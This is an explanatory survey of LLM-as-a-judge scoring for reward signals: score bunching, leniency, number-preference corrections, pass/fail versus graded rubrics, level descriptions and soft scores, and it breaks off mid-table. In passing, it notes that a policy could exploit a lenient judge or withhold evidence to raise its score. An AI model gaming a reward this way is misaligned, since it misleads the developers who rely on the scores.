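Training a model to follow instructions, known as alignment, may also narrow its scores. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four small models rate translations from 0 to 9 before and after alignment. The scores were scattered before alignment, but many were concentrated around 8 afterwards, even for language pairs whose human ratings had quite different distributions.

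Alignment still raised the correlation with human ratings in 24 of 28 combinations of a model and a language pair. All four exceptions involved Gemma, whose scores were the most concentrated. On English–German translations, its correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.08.

Across the combinations, scores that were more sharply peaked tended to agree less with human ratings (correlation −0.60). Some of this may come from the data, because human ratings of the English–German translations were also bunched, which makes a high correlation harder to reach. Sato and colleagues tried changing the temperature, recalibrating the scores and changing the range. Changing the range helped most, but they found no general rule for choosing one.

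How often models give the most favourable score also depends on what they are asked to rate. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models rated their own answers from 1 to 10. They gave the most favourable score 37% of the time when rating their confidence (a 10), but only 6% of the time when rating the effort an answer took (a 1). Confidence ratings also separated right answers from wrong ones better on tasks where the ratings varied more, though the correlation was modest, at 0.32.

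### Judges that avoid the ends

Some judges bunch their scores toward the middle of the scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet rate drawings of clocks, a common test for cognitive impairment. The scale ran from 0 to 5 with a description of every level, and the test set had about 100 drawings at each level. The models often gave a 1 to drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to drawings that deserved a 5.

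When the correct score is 0 or 5, an error can only move it towards the middle, so any imperfect rater will underuse the end points to some extent. But image models trained on human scores closely reproduced the human distribution, while the language models gave too few 0s and 5s. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples, five for each level, did not remove the effect. For a policy that already produces good work, the result is the same as a ceiling, because good and excellent attempts both get a 4.

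In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a panel of judges scored essays from ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam, from 0 to 1000. On average, they scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human mark and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Sorting essays by human marks exaggerates this contrast, because some of the highest marks are partly due to luck, and even a perfect judge would score those essays lower.

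The judges also differed in severity. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. Switching judges without changing the pass mark could therefore change the reward considerably.

Essay grades can also cluster well below the top of the scale. In *CBEVAL* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024), a model graded 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100. It strongly favoured multiples of five, and its most common grade was 65.

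### Measuring a preference for numbers

A judge might give some scores more often because it tends to produce those numbers regardless of the text it is grading. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, tested this by asking five small models for a random whole number within a range. They averaged each number's probability over ten wordings of the request.

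An unbiased model would be equally likely to choose any number. Llama and Prometheus, a model trained for judging, tended to choose the highest numbers. Gemma tended to choose numbers at both ends of the range, and Qwen and Mistral tended to choose 1. These tendencies changed with the range, and also when the request came after the instructions for a grading task.

The researchers then used these preferences to correct the judge's probabilities. For each score, the correction is:

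corrected probability ∝ judge's probability × (even probability / random-number probability)^λ

On a five-score scale, the even probability is 0.2. The researchers used examples with human ratings to choose the strength λ, which is between 0.1 and 1. Suppose a judge gives probability 0.6 to a 5 and 0.4 to a 4, but chooses 5 with probability 0.4 and 4 with probability 0.1 when asked for a random number. With λ = 0.5, the corrected probabilities are 0.43 for 5 and 0.57 for 4, and the soft score falls from 4.6 to 4.43.

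These are the average Spearman correlations with human ratings across the five models. The last column is for an older method that measures the preference by giving the judge an empty input, such as "N/A".

| Task | No correction | Random numbers | Random numbers, with task instructions | Empty input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.715 | 0.681 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.581 | 0.617 | 0.628 |
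| Coherence of a summary | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.380 | 0.368 |
| Helpfulness of an answer | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.156 |

The large gain on sentence similarity comes mostly from one model. With task instructions, Llama rose from 0.07 to 0.47, while the average for the other four rose only from 0.755 to 0.776. The older method did better on two of the four tasks.

The correction did little to improve helpfulness scores, which run from 0 to 4. Most of the judges gave most answers a 3, although the most common human score was 4. The models rarely chose 3 when asked for random numbers, so the correction made 3 even more likely. The score a judge gives most often therefore isn't always the number it picks most often at random. Asato and colleagues blame the models' limited ability on this task.

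Fujinuma corrects for a judge's number preferences using a second, smaller model. On a five-point scale numbered 2 to 6, Llama models tended to write 4 and Qwen models 2, and small and large models from the same family had similar preferences. The method, contrastive decoding, takes the large model's log-probability for each score and subtracts a weighted version of the small model's, which removes some of the preference they share. The benefit depended on both the judge and the numbering. For Qwen2.5 14B, the method raised the correlation with human ratings by 0.11 on the 2–6 numbering, but by only 0.002 on 1–5. For Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the correlation by 0.08 on both 2–6 and 1–5, and lowered it by about 0.02 on 0–4 and 3–7.

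### Leniency, and rating several outputs together

To measure leniency, a researcher needs to know how many outputs deserve each score. Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini write 540 job applications. The prompt for each one specified which fifth of applicants it should fall in by quality, and each fifth was equally likely. Another instance of the model, which wasn't given the intended quality, rated the applications from 1 to 5.

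One version of the scale used general labels, from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding". The other assigned 5 to the top 20% of applications, 4 to the next 20%, and so on. The model rated applications one at a time, in groups of three and in groups of five. The shares below come from the published results for single applications and groups of five. A perfect rater would give each score to about 20% of applications.

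| Scale and format | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General labels, one at a time | 0% | 16% | 19% | 41% | 24% |
| General labels, five together | 9% | 16% | 23% | 26% | 26% |
| Prescribed distribution, one at a time | 10% | 9% | 12% | 40% | 29% |
| Prescribed distribution, five together | 19% | 15% | 19% | 24% | 24% |

When the model rated one application at a time on a scale with general labels, it almost never gave a 1. It gave a 4 to 89% of applications from the middle fifth and 75% of those from the next fifth up, so it often tied average applicants with good ones. Prescribing a distribution of scores led it to use the lowest score but didn't reduce the share of 4s and 5s. Rating five applications together reduced that share on both scales.

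Rating five applications together also made the scores more accurate. With general labels, their average distance from the intended level fell from 0.75 to 0.51. Prescribing a distribution made little difference to accuracy. Because GPT-5-mini also wrote the applications, some of the apparent leniency may come from "bad" applications that were better than intended.

Comparison helped less when the prompt contained little evidence. Rilke and Sliwka also gave GPT-5-mini only the names of company bosses and their firms, and asked it to sort the bosses into fifths by performance. It put 0.2% of them in the bottom fifth when rating them one at a time and 0.8% when rating them in groups of five. Rating them in groups also raised the average score.

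When the model instead rated the workers from the typing experiment, the prompt gave the average and spread of performance for all workers. The model saw only one worker at a time, but it still put between 16% and 22% of them in each fifth of the scale. This suggests that information about typical performance can partly replace direct comparison.

A policy's attempts at one task form a natural group for joint rating. Requiring the judge's scores within that group to follow a set distribution is riskier, because the judge would have to give different scores to eight equally good attempts. Group normalisation would then turn those differences into advantages as large as those from real differences in quality.

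## Pass/fail verdicts, labelled levels and bare numbers

A developer can prevent a judge from favouring 95 over 92 by offering neither number in the prompt. The developer can instead ask for a pass or a fail, which leaves the judge one threshold to set, or describe each level in words, which tells the judge where the thresholds are.

### Partial credit

StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) gives a practical reason for choosing pass/fail. StepFun, a Chinese AI company, trained a 32-billion-parameter agent to research open-ended questions and write reports. During training, a judge checked each report against a list of weighted criteria, at first rating each criterion as fully satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). StepFun found that strong models agreed less with one another, and with human experts, on "partially satisfied" than on the other two levels.

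StepFun therefore merged the three levels into two. Required content earns a 1 only if the report fully satisfies the requirement, and a partial fault counts as a full one. StepFun also wanted to stop the agent from earning half marks for poor work.

StepFun gives no figures for the disagreement. Some of it would arise with any judge, because the middle level can be confused with two neighbouring levels and each end with only one.

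Merging also doesn't remove the doubt about partial cases. Suppose a judge always recognises full satisfaction and complete failure, but calls partial work "partially satisfied" in only 60% of gradings, "fully" in 20% and "not" in 20%. With three levels, partial work earns 0.5 on average. After "partially" is merged with "not", it earns 1 in 20% of gradings and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.2. The gap between full and partial work widens from 0.5 to 0.8, while the gap between partial work and complete failure shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2. This suits a policy that often satisfies the criterion fully. A weaker policy that has only managed partial work is rewarded rarely, and so earns little on average.

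Comparisons of accuracy tend to make pass/fail verdicts look better than they are. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 invented chatbot conversations with known labels. The model matched the label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only pass/fail criterion, and 38% to 58% of the time on four graded criteria such as helpfulness. But its graded verdicts were within one level of the label 85% to 93% of the time. A guess is also more likely to be right with two options than with several, and factual accuracy may be easier to judge than helpfulness on any scale.

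Two judges can also disagree about a pass/fail criterion. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash check research reports against 931 such criteria, the two models gave different verdicts 21.5% of the time. They disagreed on 28% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, and at about half that rate on criteria that concerned depth or listing items.

Pass/fail verdicts are very accurate when the judge is given the correct answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models grade 600 answers to hard exam questions, using verified answers as a reference. On average, 96.5% of the models' verdicts were right. The true figure may be a little lower, because for 553 of the 600 answers the researchers treated the judges' own near-unanimous verdict as correct. On the other 47, which people resolved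 by hand, changing the model changed the verdict 36.5% of the time.

### When both verdicts are defensible

A forced verdict also hides the difference between a clear case and a doubtful one. Suppose half of the people rating an answer are sure it should pass and half are sure it should fail. For a second answer, everyone thinks either verdict is reasonable and picks one at random. Both answers have a 50% pass rate, although people disagree about the first and agree that the second is borderline.

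*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choice with asking raters to select every option they consider reasonable. With the second method, raters can answer a yes/no question with "yes", "no" or both. Forced choice makes raters who would select both pick one, and people may pick differently from an LLM judge.

Forcing a judge to give pass/fail verdicts can make a good judge look bad. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 60 are clear cases and 40 could reasonably pass or fail. People give those 40 the benefit of the doubt and pass them. Judge X gets all 60 clear cases right but fails the other 40, so it agrees with people 60% of the time. Judge Y gets 20 of the clear cases wrong but passes the other 40, so it agrees 80% of the time. A developer who compares only forced verdicts would choose Y.

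Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The usual way of validating judges chose one that performed 34% worse than the one their own method chose. They suggest adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it when both answers are reasonable.

This doesn't necessarily contradict StepFun's decision to drop the middle level, because the two middle levels have different meanings. "Partially satisfied" describes a degree of quality, while "maybe" is a statement about the evidence or the wording of the criterion. A judge given only "partially satisfied" may use it for both, which could be one reason judges disagree about it.

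Rao and Callison-Burch's software offers a third kind of answer, "cannot assess", for attempts that don't contain enough information. The developer then has to decide how to score that answer. Leaving the criterion out of the total creates an incentive to withhold evidence. An attempt that passes two of three equally weighted criteria and fails the third scores 0.67, but if it leaves out the evidence needed to assess the third, its score rises to 1.0.

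### Adding up pass/fail criteria

A checklist of ten equally weighted pass/fail criteria gives eleven possible scores, from zero to ten passes. If an attempt must pass all ten to earn a reward, only two scores are possible.

Some of the eleven scores are more useful than others. Suppose a policy has an independent 90% chance of passing each criterion. Then 93% of its attempts pass eight, nine or ten criteria, and 31% of pairs of attempts get the same score. Under the all-or-nothing rule, 35% of attempts earn the reward and 55% of pairs tie.

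The all-or-nothing rule also magnifies the judge's errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash matched the human graders of college chemistry exams on 78% of pass/fail criteria, or 81% after seeing five marked examples. If a judge is right on 80% of criteria and its errors are independent, a perfect attempt passes all ten criteria only 11% of the time, and an attempt that fails one criterion still earns the reward 3% of the time. With a judge that is right on 95% of criteria, those figures are 60% and 3%.

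Adding up the verdicts is less sensitive to errors. With the 80% judge, each criterion an attempt actually satisfies raises its total by 0.6 on average, and the total has a standard deviation of about 1.3. An attempt that satisfies eight criteria therefore outscores one that satisfies six about 75% of the time, counting ties as half. Real errors probably aren't independent, because a judge that misreads an attempt may get several criteria wrong at once.

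Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights. Rao and Callison-Burch use this formula when at least one weight is positive:

score = (weights of satisfied criteria − weights of faults found) / total positive weight

The formula replaces negative results with 0. For the train-booking agent, finding the right train might be worth 3 points, entering it in the calendar 2 and getting the times right 1, with a penalty of 4 for buying a ticket nobody asked for. An agent that finds the right train but buys a ticket gets (3 − 4) / 6, which becomes 0. An agent that finds the wrong train and buys a ticket also gets 0, so the policy learns nothing from the difference.

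#### One rubric or a list of verdicts

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), compared both approaches with expert marks. In the first, the judge gave one score using a rubric that described every possible score. In the second, it gave a separate pass/fail verdict on each item, and the researchers added up the verdicts. The BioTAQ dataset contains 48 answers to biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 criteria. The TwistDNA dataset contains 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA through a company's software. Experts marked these attempts from 0 to 6. The table gives the average error as a share of the score range.

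| Judge | BioTAQ, one score | BioTAQ, items added | TwistDNA, one score | TwistDNA, items added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

On BioTAQ, separate verdicts helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to apply many criteria at once. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance, but the improvement for Claude 3.5 Haiku is large. On TwistDNA, a single score worked better than separate verdicts for all five judges.

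Dev and colleagues also had a model break general rubrics into weighted sub-criteria. This raised the error for every judge on student essays, and roughly doubled or tripled it on HarmBench, a test of whether chatbots comply with harmful requests. Human marks on HarmBench ran from 0 to 3. An average over nine sub-criteria tends to fall between 0 and 3, which adds error whenever the human mark is at either end.

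These results are weaker evidence about rewards than about marking. A judge that is slightly too strict on every item has a larger error, but group normalisation would cancel the difference. The study doesn't report whether summed verdicts ranked the answers better than single scores did.

### Words against numbers

In a search engine, a judge can score how relevant each document is to a query and sort the documents by score. In *Beyond Yes and No*, Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2023) tested several sets of relevance options on eight collections of queries and documents, using soft scores from FLAN PaLM 2 S, a Google model. They measured the rankings with NDCG@10, which is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results. A perfect score is 1.

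| Options | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| yes, no | 0.477 |
| relevant, not relevant | 0.479 |
| not, somewhat, highly relevant | 0.499 |
| not, somewhat, highly, perfectly relevant | 0.497 |
| 0–2 | 0.477 |
| 0–4 | 0.502 |

With three levels, word labels did better than numbers. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 did no better than yes and no, perhaps because the prompt didn't explain what a 1 meant. But five bare numbers did as well as three word labels. Results stayed about the same for scales up to 0–8 and fell for 0–9 and 0–10.

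Adding "somewhat relevant" gave the judge a label for documents that were neither good answers nor useless. With only two options, many documents that the 0–4 scale could separate got soft scores close to 1. The middle option helped even on a collection whose human labels were only "relevant" or "not relevant", so the gain didn't come from matching the human scale.

The middle option may help just by being in the prompt. Zhuang and colleagues ranked documents by the probability of "highly relevant" alone and got 0.501, about the same as with the full soft score. When they used only the label the judge wrote (a hard score), the results fell to 0.399 with three word labels, 0.426 with four and 0.445 with a 0–4 scale, largely because many documents tied. A fourth label can therefore improve hard scores even if it doesn't improve soft ones.

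#### Labels that name no quality

Lee and colleagues found that scores on a five-number scale matched scores on a ten-number scale better than they matched ratings on five agree/disagree levels, which seems to favour numbers over words. They also found that yes/no answers matched 1–10 scores poorly. But some of the mismatch may be noise.

Lee and colleagues graded each reply for harmlessness five times on every scale and measured agreement among the five scores with Krippendorff's alpha. Their results can be used to check whether two scales differ only by noise. If they do, the agreement between the scales should be close to the geometric mean of their alphas. The "noise only" columns below give this rough estimate.

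| Scales compared | GPT-4 | GPT-4, noise only | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 and 1–10 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 1–5 and agree/disagree | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| yes/no and 1–10 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

For GPT-4, noise can explain the whole mismatch between numeric scores and agree/disagree labels. The labels made its scores less repeatable but didn't change what the scores measured. For Llama, a much weaker model, the two sets of scores were almost unrelated. The prompt may be part of the reason, because its template names a quality such as harmlessness and lists the options but contains no statement to agree or disagree with.

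Noise doesn't explain the yes/no result for either model. Lee and colleagues had to convert the 1–10 scores to yes or no to compare the two scales, so a judge that says "yes" to replies it would score 4 looks inconsistent if the cut-off is 5. They had no human ratings for these comparisons, so the results don't show which scale was more accurate.

### Describing each level

A fuller prompt describes the work that deserves each score. In the train-booking example, attempt C finds the right train but enters it in the calendar with the arrival time ten minutes off. Here are three ways to define a 1–5 scale for judging it, along with a fourth prompt that gives only the numbers.

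| Score | Ends only | All five, lenient | All five, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing the user can use | nothing the user can use | wrong train |
| 2 | | useful information, but no suitable train | right train, no calendar entry |
| 3 | | right train, no calendar entry | calendar entry contains an error |
| 4 | | both steps done, with a minor error | all correct, but poorly explained to the user |
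| 5 | fully correct | fully correct | all correct and clearly explained |

With bare numbers, the judge has no guidance on whether ten minutes matters and might give a 4 or a 5. The labelled ends rule out a 5, because the entry isn't fully correct, but don't specify how much to deduct. Suppose the judge gives a 4 in both cases. The lenient descriptions also lead to a 4, and the strict ones to a 3.

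Suppose attempts A, B and D get 2, 3 and 5 with bare numbers, 1, 3 and 5 with labelled ends or the lenient descriptions, and 1, 2 and 5 with the strict ones. All four prompts rank the attempts in the same order, but attempt C's group-relative advantage is +0.45 with bare numbers, +0.51 with labelled ends or lenient descriptions, and +0.17 with strict ones. If the developer sets a pass mark of 4, the strict wording turns C from a pass into a fail because it moves the cut points, not because the judge detects anything new in C.

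#### Ends or all five

The lenient descriptions of levels 2, 3 and 4 changed nothing in this example, because they only spelled out what the judge would have guessed. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, found much the same on BiGGen Bench, a set of varied tasks with hand-written descriptions of the scores from 1 to 5. Describing only 1 and 5 gave the highest correlation with human scores, though describing all five was nearly as good. (People's results are also mixed when every point has a label.)

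Removing all the criteria lowered the correlation more. For GPT-4o, it fell from 0.666 to 0.591 with a model answer in the prompt, and about twice as far without one, from 0.638 to 0.487. For Llama 3.1 70B, it fell by 0.086 with a model answer and by 0.235 without one. Many tasks that rely on a judge for reward have no model answer, so clear criteria matter more for them than for tests that supply one.

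Yamauchi and colleagues replaced the criteria with a general request to consider helpfulness, accuracy and similar qualities. This removed the name of the quality being graded as well as the descriptions of the levels.

#### What descriptions add to a name

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, separated the two. One prompt contained only an instruction to rate overall quality from 1 to 5, a second named the quality to rate, such as coherence, and a third also defined that quality and described every score. The table gives correlations with human ratings, averaged over eight datasets.

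| Judge | Overall quality | Quality named | Every score described |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, nearly all of the gain came from naming the quality. Descriptions helped the two smallest models most and made Phi-3 worse.

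They also helped more with unusual qualities. On two datasets of creative stories, where people had rated qualities such as surprise and empathy, the average correlation rose from 0.262 to 0.318 and from 0.273 to 0.340. For step-by-step reasoning, it rose from 0.349 to 0.392. It barely changed for ordinary summaries and conversation, probably because the models could already interpret words like "fluent" and "coherent" well.

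Describing what each score means can have large effects in either direction, which averages hide. On one dataset, descriptions raised the correlation for harmlessness from 0.749 to 0.928 but lowered it for insightfulness from 0.444 to 0.339. A description can replace the model's sound general idea of a quality with a narrow or clumsy one.

Describing the score levels doesn't give a judge knowledge it lacks. For example, explaining that a 1 means "wrong" doesn't help with a solution that the judge fails to recognise as wrong. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of logical correctness had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B's. GPT-4 Turbo was the only judge that gave low scores to wrong solutions, while the others mostly gave them high scores.

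#### Stricter without being more accurate

In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test on exam answers, more detailed grading instructions moved the judges' cut point between pass and fail. The shortest prompt contained only the question of whether the answer was correct, and the longest added detailed rules, a reasoning procedure and examples. The amount of detail changed accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on average, but wrong answers that the judges passed fell from 81% of their errors with the short prompt to 52% with the long one.

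At the average error rate, a judge makes 21 mistakes on 600 answers. With the short prompt, it would pass about 17 wrong answers and fail 4 right ones. With the long prompt, it would pass about 11 wrong answers and fail 10 right ones. A developer might well prefer the long prompt, especially if the policy is likely to exploit a lenient judge, but it doesn't make the judge better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

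In the same study, descriptions did improve agreement on toxicity ratings. The judges rated 521 sentences on scales of 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted all the scores to a seven-point range and compared them with ratings from 15 people per sentence. On the −3 to 3 scale, the judges rated sentences an average of 0.31 points more toxic than people did. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think 0 was the problem, because it reads as "neutral". A sentence with nothing toxic in it belongs at −3, but a judge may well call it neutral and give it a 0.

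A long prompt that explained every value reduced this error. Across all four scales, it raised Krippendorff's alpha between judges and people from 0.910 to 0.941, with most of the gain coming from the −3 to 3 scale. For sentiment, where 0 does mean neutral, alpha stayed at about 0.96 whatever the prompt. The long prompt also contained examples, which may explain some of the improvement.

A developer can distinguish the two effects by comparing the judge's scores with a sample of human ratings. If a new description changes the average score but not the rank correlation with the human ratings, it has probably only moved the cut points. If the rank correlation also rises, the description has improved how the judge assesses the quality being rated.

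### The order and names of the levels

A judge's scores depend on the order in which the prompt lists the level descriptions, even when the descriptions stay the same. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) listed the levels from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5. The table gives the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench and the Spearman correlation with human scores for each order.

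| Judge | Scores changed | Correlation, 1 first | Correlation, 5 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 0.567 | 0.584 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 0.534 | 0.538 |
| Qwen3 32B | 29% | 0.542 | 0.557 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31% | 0.507 | 0.538 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46% | 0.509 | 0.522 |

Putting 5 first improved all five correlations slightly. On a second dataset with human scores, it improved three and lowered two. Nearly half of Qwen3 8B's scores changed, typically by one point, but the model's agreement with human scores stayed about the same.

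This suggests that many of the one-point differences between answers were arbitrary, so the scale effectively has fewer than five levels. Some of the changes may be ordinary noise. Using one order throughout training at least keeps the reward consistent. Changing the order halfway through would shift rewards for reasons unrelated to the policy.

Renaming the levels had a similar effect. Using the letters E to A instead of numbers changed between 18% and 31% of scores on BiGGen Bench, depending on the judge, and using Roman numerals changed between 17% and 33%. Correlations with human scores moved by less than 0.03 in either direction. Li, Dou and colleagues recommend trying letters or a descending order, but the best choice differed between judges, so there is no reason to expect any particular one to work for a new judge.

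Showing the judge an answer with a score attached has a stronger effect. Li, Dou and colleagues began their study after they added one example of a 4-point answer to a prompt for grading a financial assistant and the scores of unrelated answers shifted. In their experiments, examples scored from 1 to 4 pulled several judges' scores towards the example's score. An example scored 5 changed between 35% and 46% of scores on BiGGen Bench, but it consistently gave some of the highest correlations with human scores. Unlike a mediocre answer, which may mainly suggest a number, a perfect answer shows the judge what to look for.

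*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats choosing a described level as a multiple-choice question, in which a model may prefer an option because of its place in the list. Tests on six judges and four datasets found such preferences, which differed between models. The remedy is to grade each answer several times with the levels in different orders, so that each score appears equally often in each position. With five levels, this takes at least five gradings per answer.

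## Getting a finer score from probabilities and repeated judgments

A judge that chooses among five described levels can still produce a reward with far more than five values. The developer can compute the reward from the probabilities the judge assigns to the levels, or average several grades for the same attempt. Neither method changes the prompt, so the scale can stay short enough to describe every level.

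### Reading the probabilities

Suppose a judge on a 1–5 scale gives two answers a 4, with these probabilities:

| Answer | 3 | 4 | 5 | Hard score | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 4.3 |

The soft score is again the probability-weighted average. If two more attempts at the task have hard scores of 4 and soft scores of 4.0 and 4.1, the hard scores give all four attempts an advantage of zero, while the soft scores give the original two answers advantages of −1.39 and +1.39. As in any nearly tied group, these advantages are useful only if the small gap in scores reflects a real difference in quality.

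Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) proposed this kind of score in *G-EVAL* for two reasons. On some tasks, one digit dominated the judge's grades, such as 3 on a 1–5 scale. The models also kept writing whole numbers when the prompt asked for decimals, which left many ties. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so the researchers had it grade each text 20 times and used the frequency of each grade instead.

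On SummEval, soft scores raised the average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. GPT-4's Kendall correlation fell from 0.446 to 0.418. *G-EVAL* attributes the higher Kendall correlation of hard scores to their many ties. Ties can raise some versions of Kendall's correlation, because these versions partly leave tied pairs out of the count. For example, if a judge ties half of all pairs and orders three-quarters of the rest correctly, breaking the ties lowers such a correlation unless the judge orders at least about 60% of the tied pairs correctly.

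A model may put some probability on text that isn't a score, such as the first word of a sentence. If the allowed scores have a total probability of 0.9, the weighted sum for the first answer comes to 3.42 instead of 3.8, and the developer has to divide by 0.9 to correct it. *TrustJudge* normalises the probabilities for this reason.

The other problem arises with scores above 9, which may take several tokens. Suppose a judge on a 1–10 scale gives probability 0.2 to 8, 0.5 to 9 and 0.3 to 10, and writes 10 as a 1 followed by a 0. A program that reads only the first token will count the 10 as a 1 and calculate a soft score of 6.4 instead of 9.1. To get the probability of a 10, the program needs to multiply the probability of the 1 by the probability that a 0 follows. A scale from 1 to 9 avoids the problem.

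### Soft scores against hard scores

The most thorough comparison comes from *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), which used pairs of answers in which people had marked one as better. Of these, 2,985 pairs came from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and 1,132 came from MT-Bench, all of them pairs on which the human raters agreed unanimously. A judge earned one point for scoring the better answer higher and half a point for a tie.

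Soft scores were more accurate than hard scores in 92 of 120 cases. The cases cover four judges and five sets of answer pairs, with and without a written explanation before the score. They use three formats: scoring each answer separately, scoring two together, and naming the better one. Because many cases share a judge or a set of pairs, the result is weaker evidence than 92 of 120 independent tests would be.

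These are the accuracies on RewardBench when the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 9:

| Judge | Hard, after explanation | Soft, after explanation | Hard, score only | Soft, score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

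Ties explain nearly all of the difference. When GPT-4o gave no explanation, its hard scores tied on 17% of pairs, and its soft scores picked the better answer in 72% of those. Since a tie already earns half a point, breaking ties this way adds about 3.7 percentage points, close to the observed gain of 4.0. On the remaining pairs, the two kinds of score were about equally accurate. A soft score is therefore roughly the hard score plus a fairly good guess about how to break ties. The guess may be less accurate for a policy's attempts at one task, which can be much closer in quality than these pairs.

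Small judges released since then show the same pattern. In *JudgeMoE*, which prompted the judges to return only a score, soft scores correlated better with human ratings than hard scores in most of the usable runs.

#### What the average leaves out

*JudgeMoE* shows that if a judge's probabilities matched how often people would give each score, the soft score would be the single number with the smallest expected squared error. Real judges' probabilities don't match those frequencies, because they also reflect the bias toward particular numbers described earlier.

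The probabilities give some indication of uncertainty. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities with the spread of human scores on answers that several people had rated. The correlation was 0.24 for helpfulness and 0.36 for correctness, but about zero for complexity and verbosity.

Averaging also discards information. A judge that gives 1 and 3 equal probability has the same soft score as one that puts all its probability on 2. *JudgeMoE* trained a small model to combine grades from six judges. The model's correlation with human ratings was 0.26 using hard scores, 0.31 using soft scores, and 0.38 using several summaries of the probabilities.

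As an alternative, Wang, Zhang and Choi lowered the score of an answer that might be bad by subtracting a measure of how far the probabilities extend below the average score. In the example, this would lower the two answers' scores from 3.8 and 4.3 to about 3.4 and 3.8. The method raised accuracy on RewardBench by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama, but made almost no difference on MT-Bench.

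#### Conflicts with direct comparisons

As described earlier, *TrustJudge* proves that soft scores can separate answers with the same hard score. The proof can't show that the better answer gets the higher soft score, because that depends on the judge.

*TrustJudge* measures how often a judge's scores for two answers conflict with its verdict when it compares them directly. For Llama 3.1 70B, hard scores on a 5-point scale conflicted with the direct comparison on 23.3% of pairs. Soft scores reduced this to 17.1%, and soft scores on a 100-point scale to 14.9%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 28.0%, 25.5% and 22.6%.

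However, equal scores count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner. Breaking those ties at random would remove half of these conflicts, so part of the improvement is not evidence of better judgment.

The paper also used the scores to choose training data for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Replacing hard 5-point scores with soft 100-point scores raised the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 20.9% to 24.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 15.1% to 18.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. With AlpacaEval's correction for answer length, the gains were only 1.4 and 1.7 points. Both the range and the kind of score changed, so the result can't be credited to soft scores alone.

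### From 9 levels to 99

If soft scores already recover the distinctions within a level, adding levels should matter less. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested this by repeating the RewardBench comparison on a scale from 1 to 99. Each cell below gives the result with 9 levels, then with 99.

| Judge | Hard scores tied | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy |
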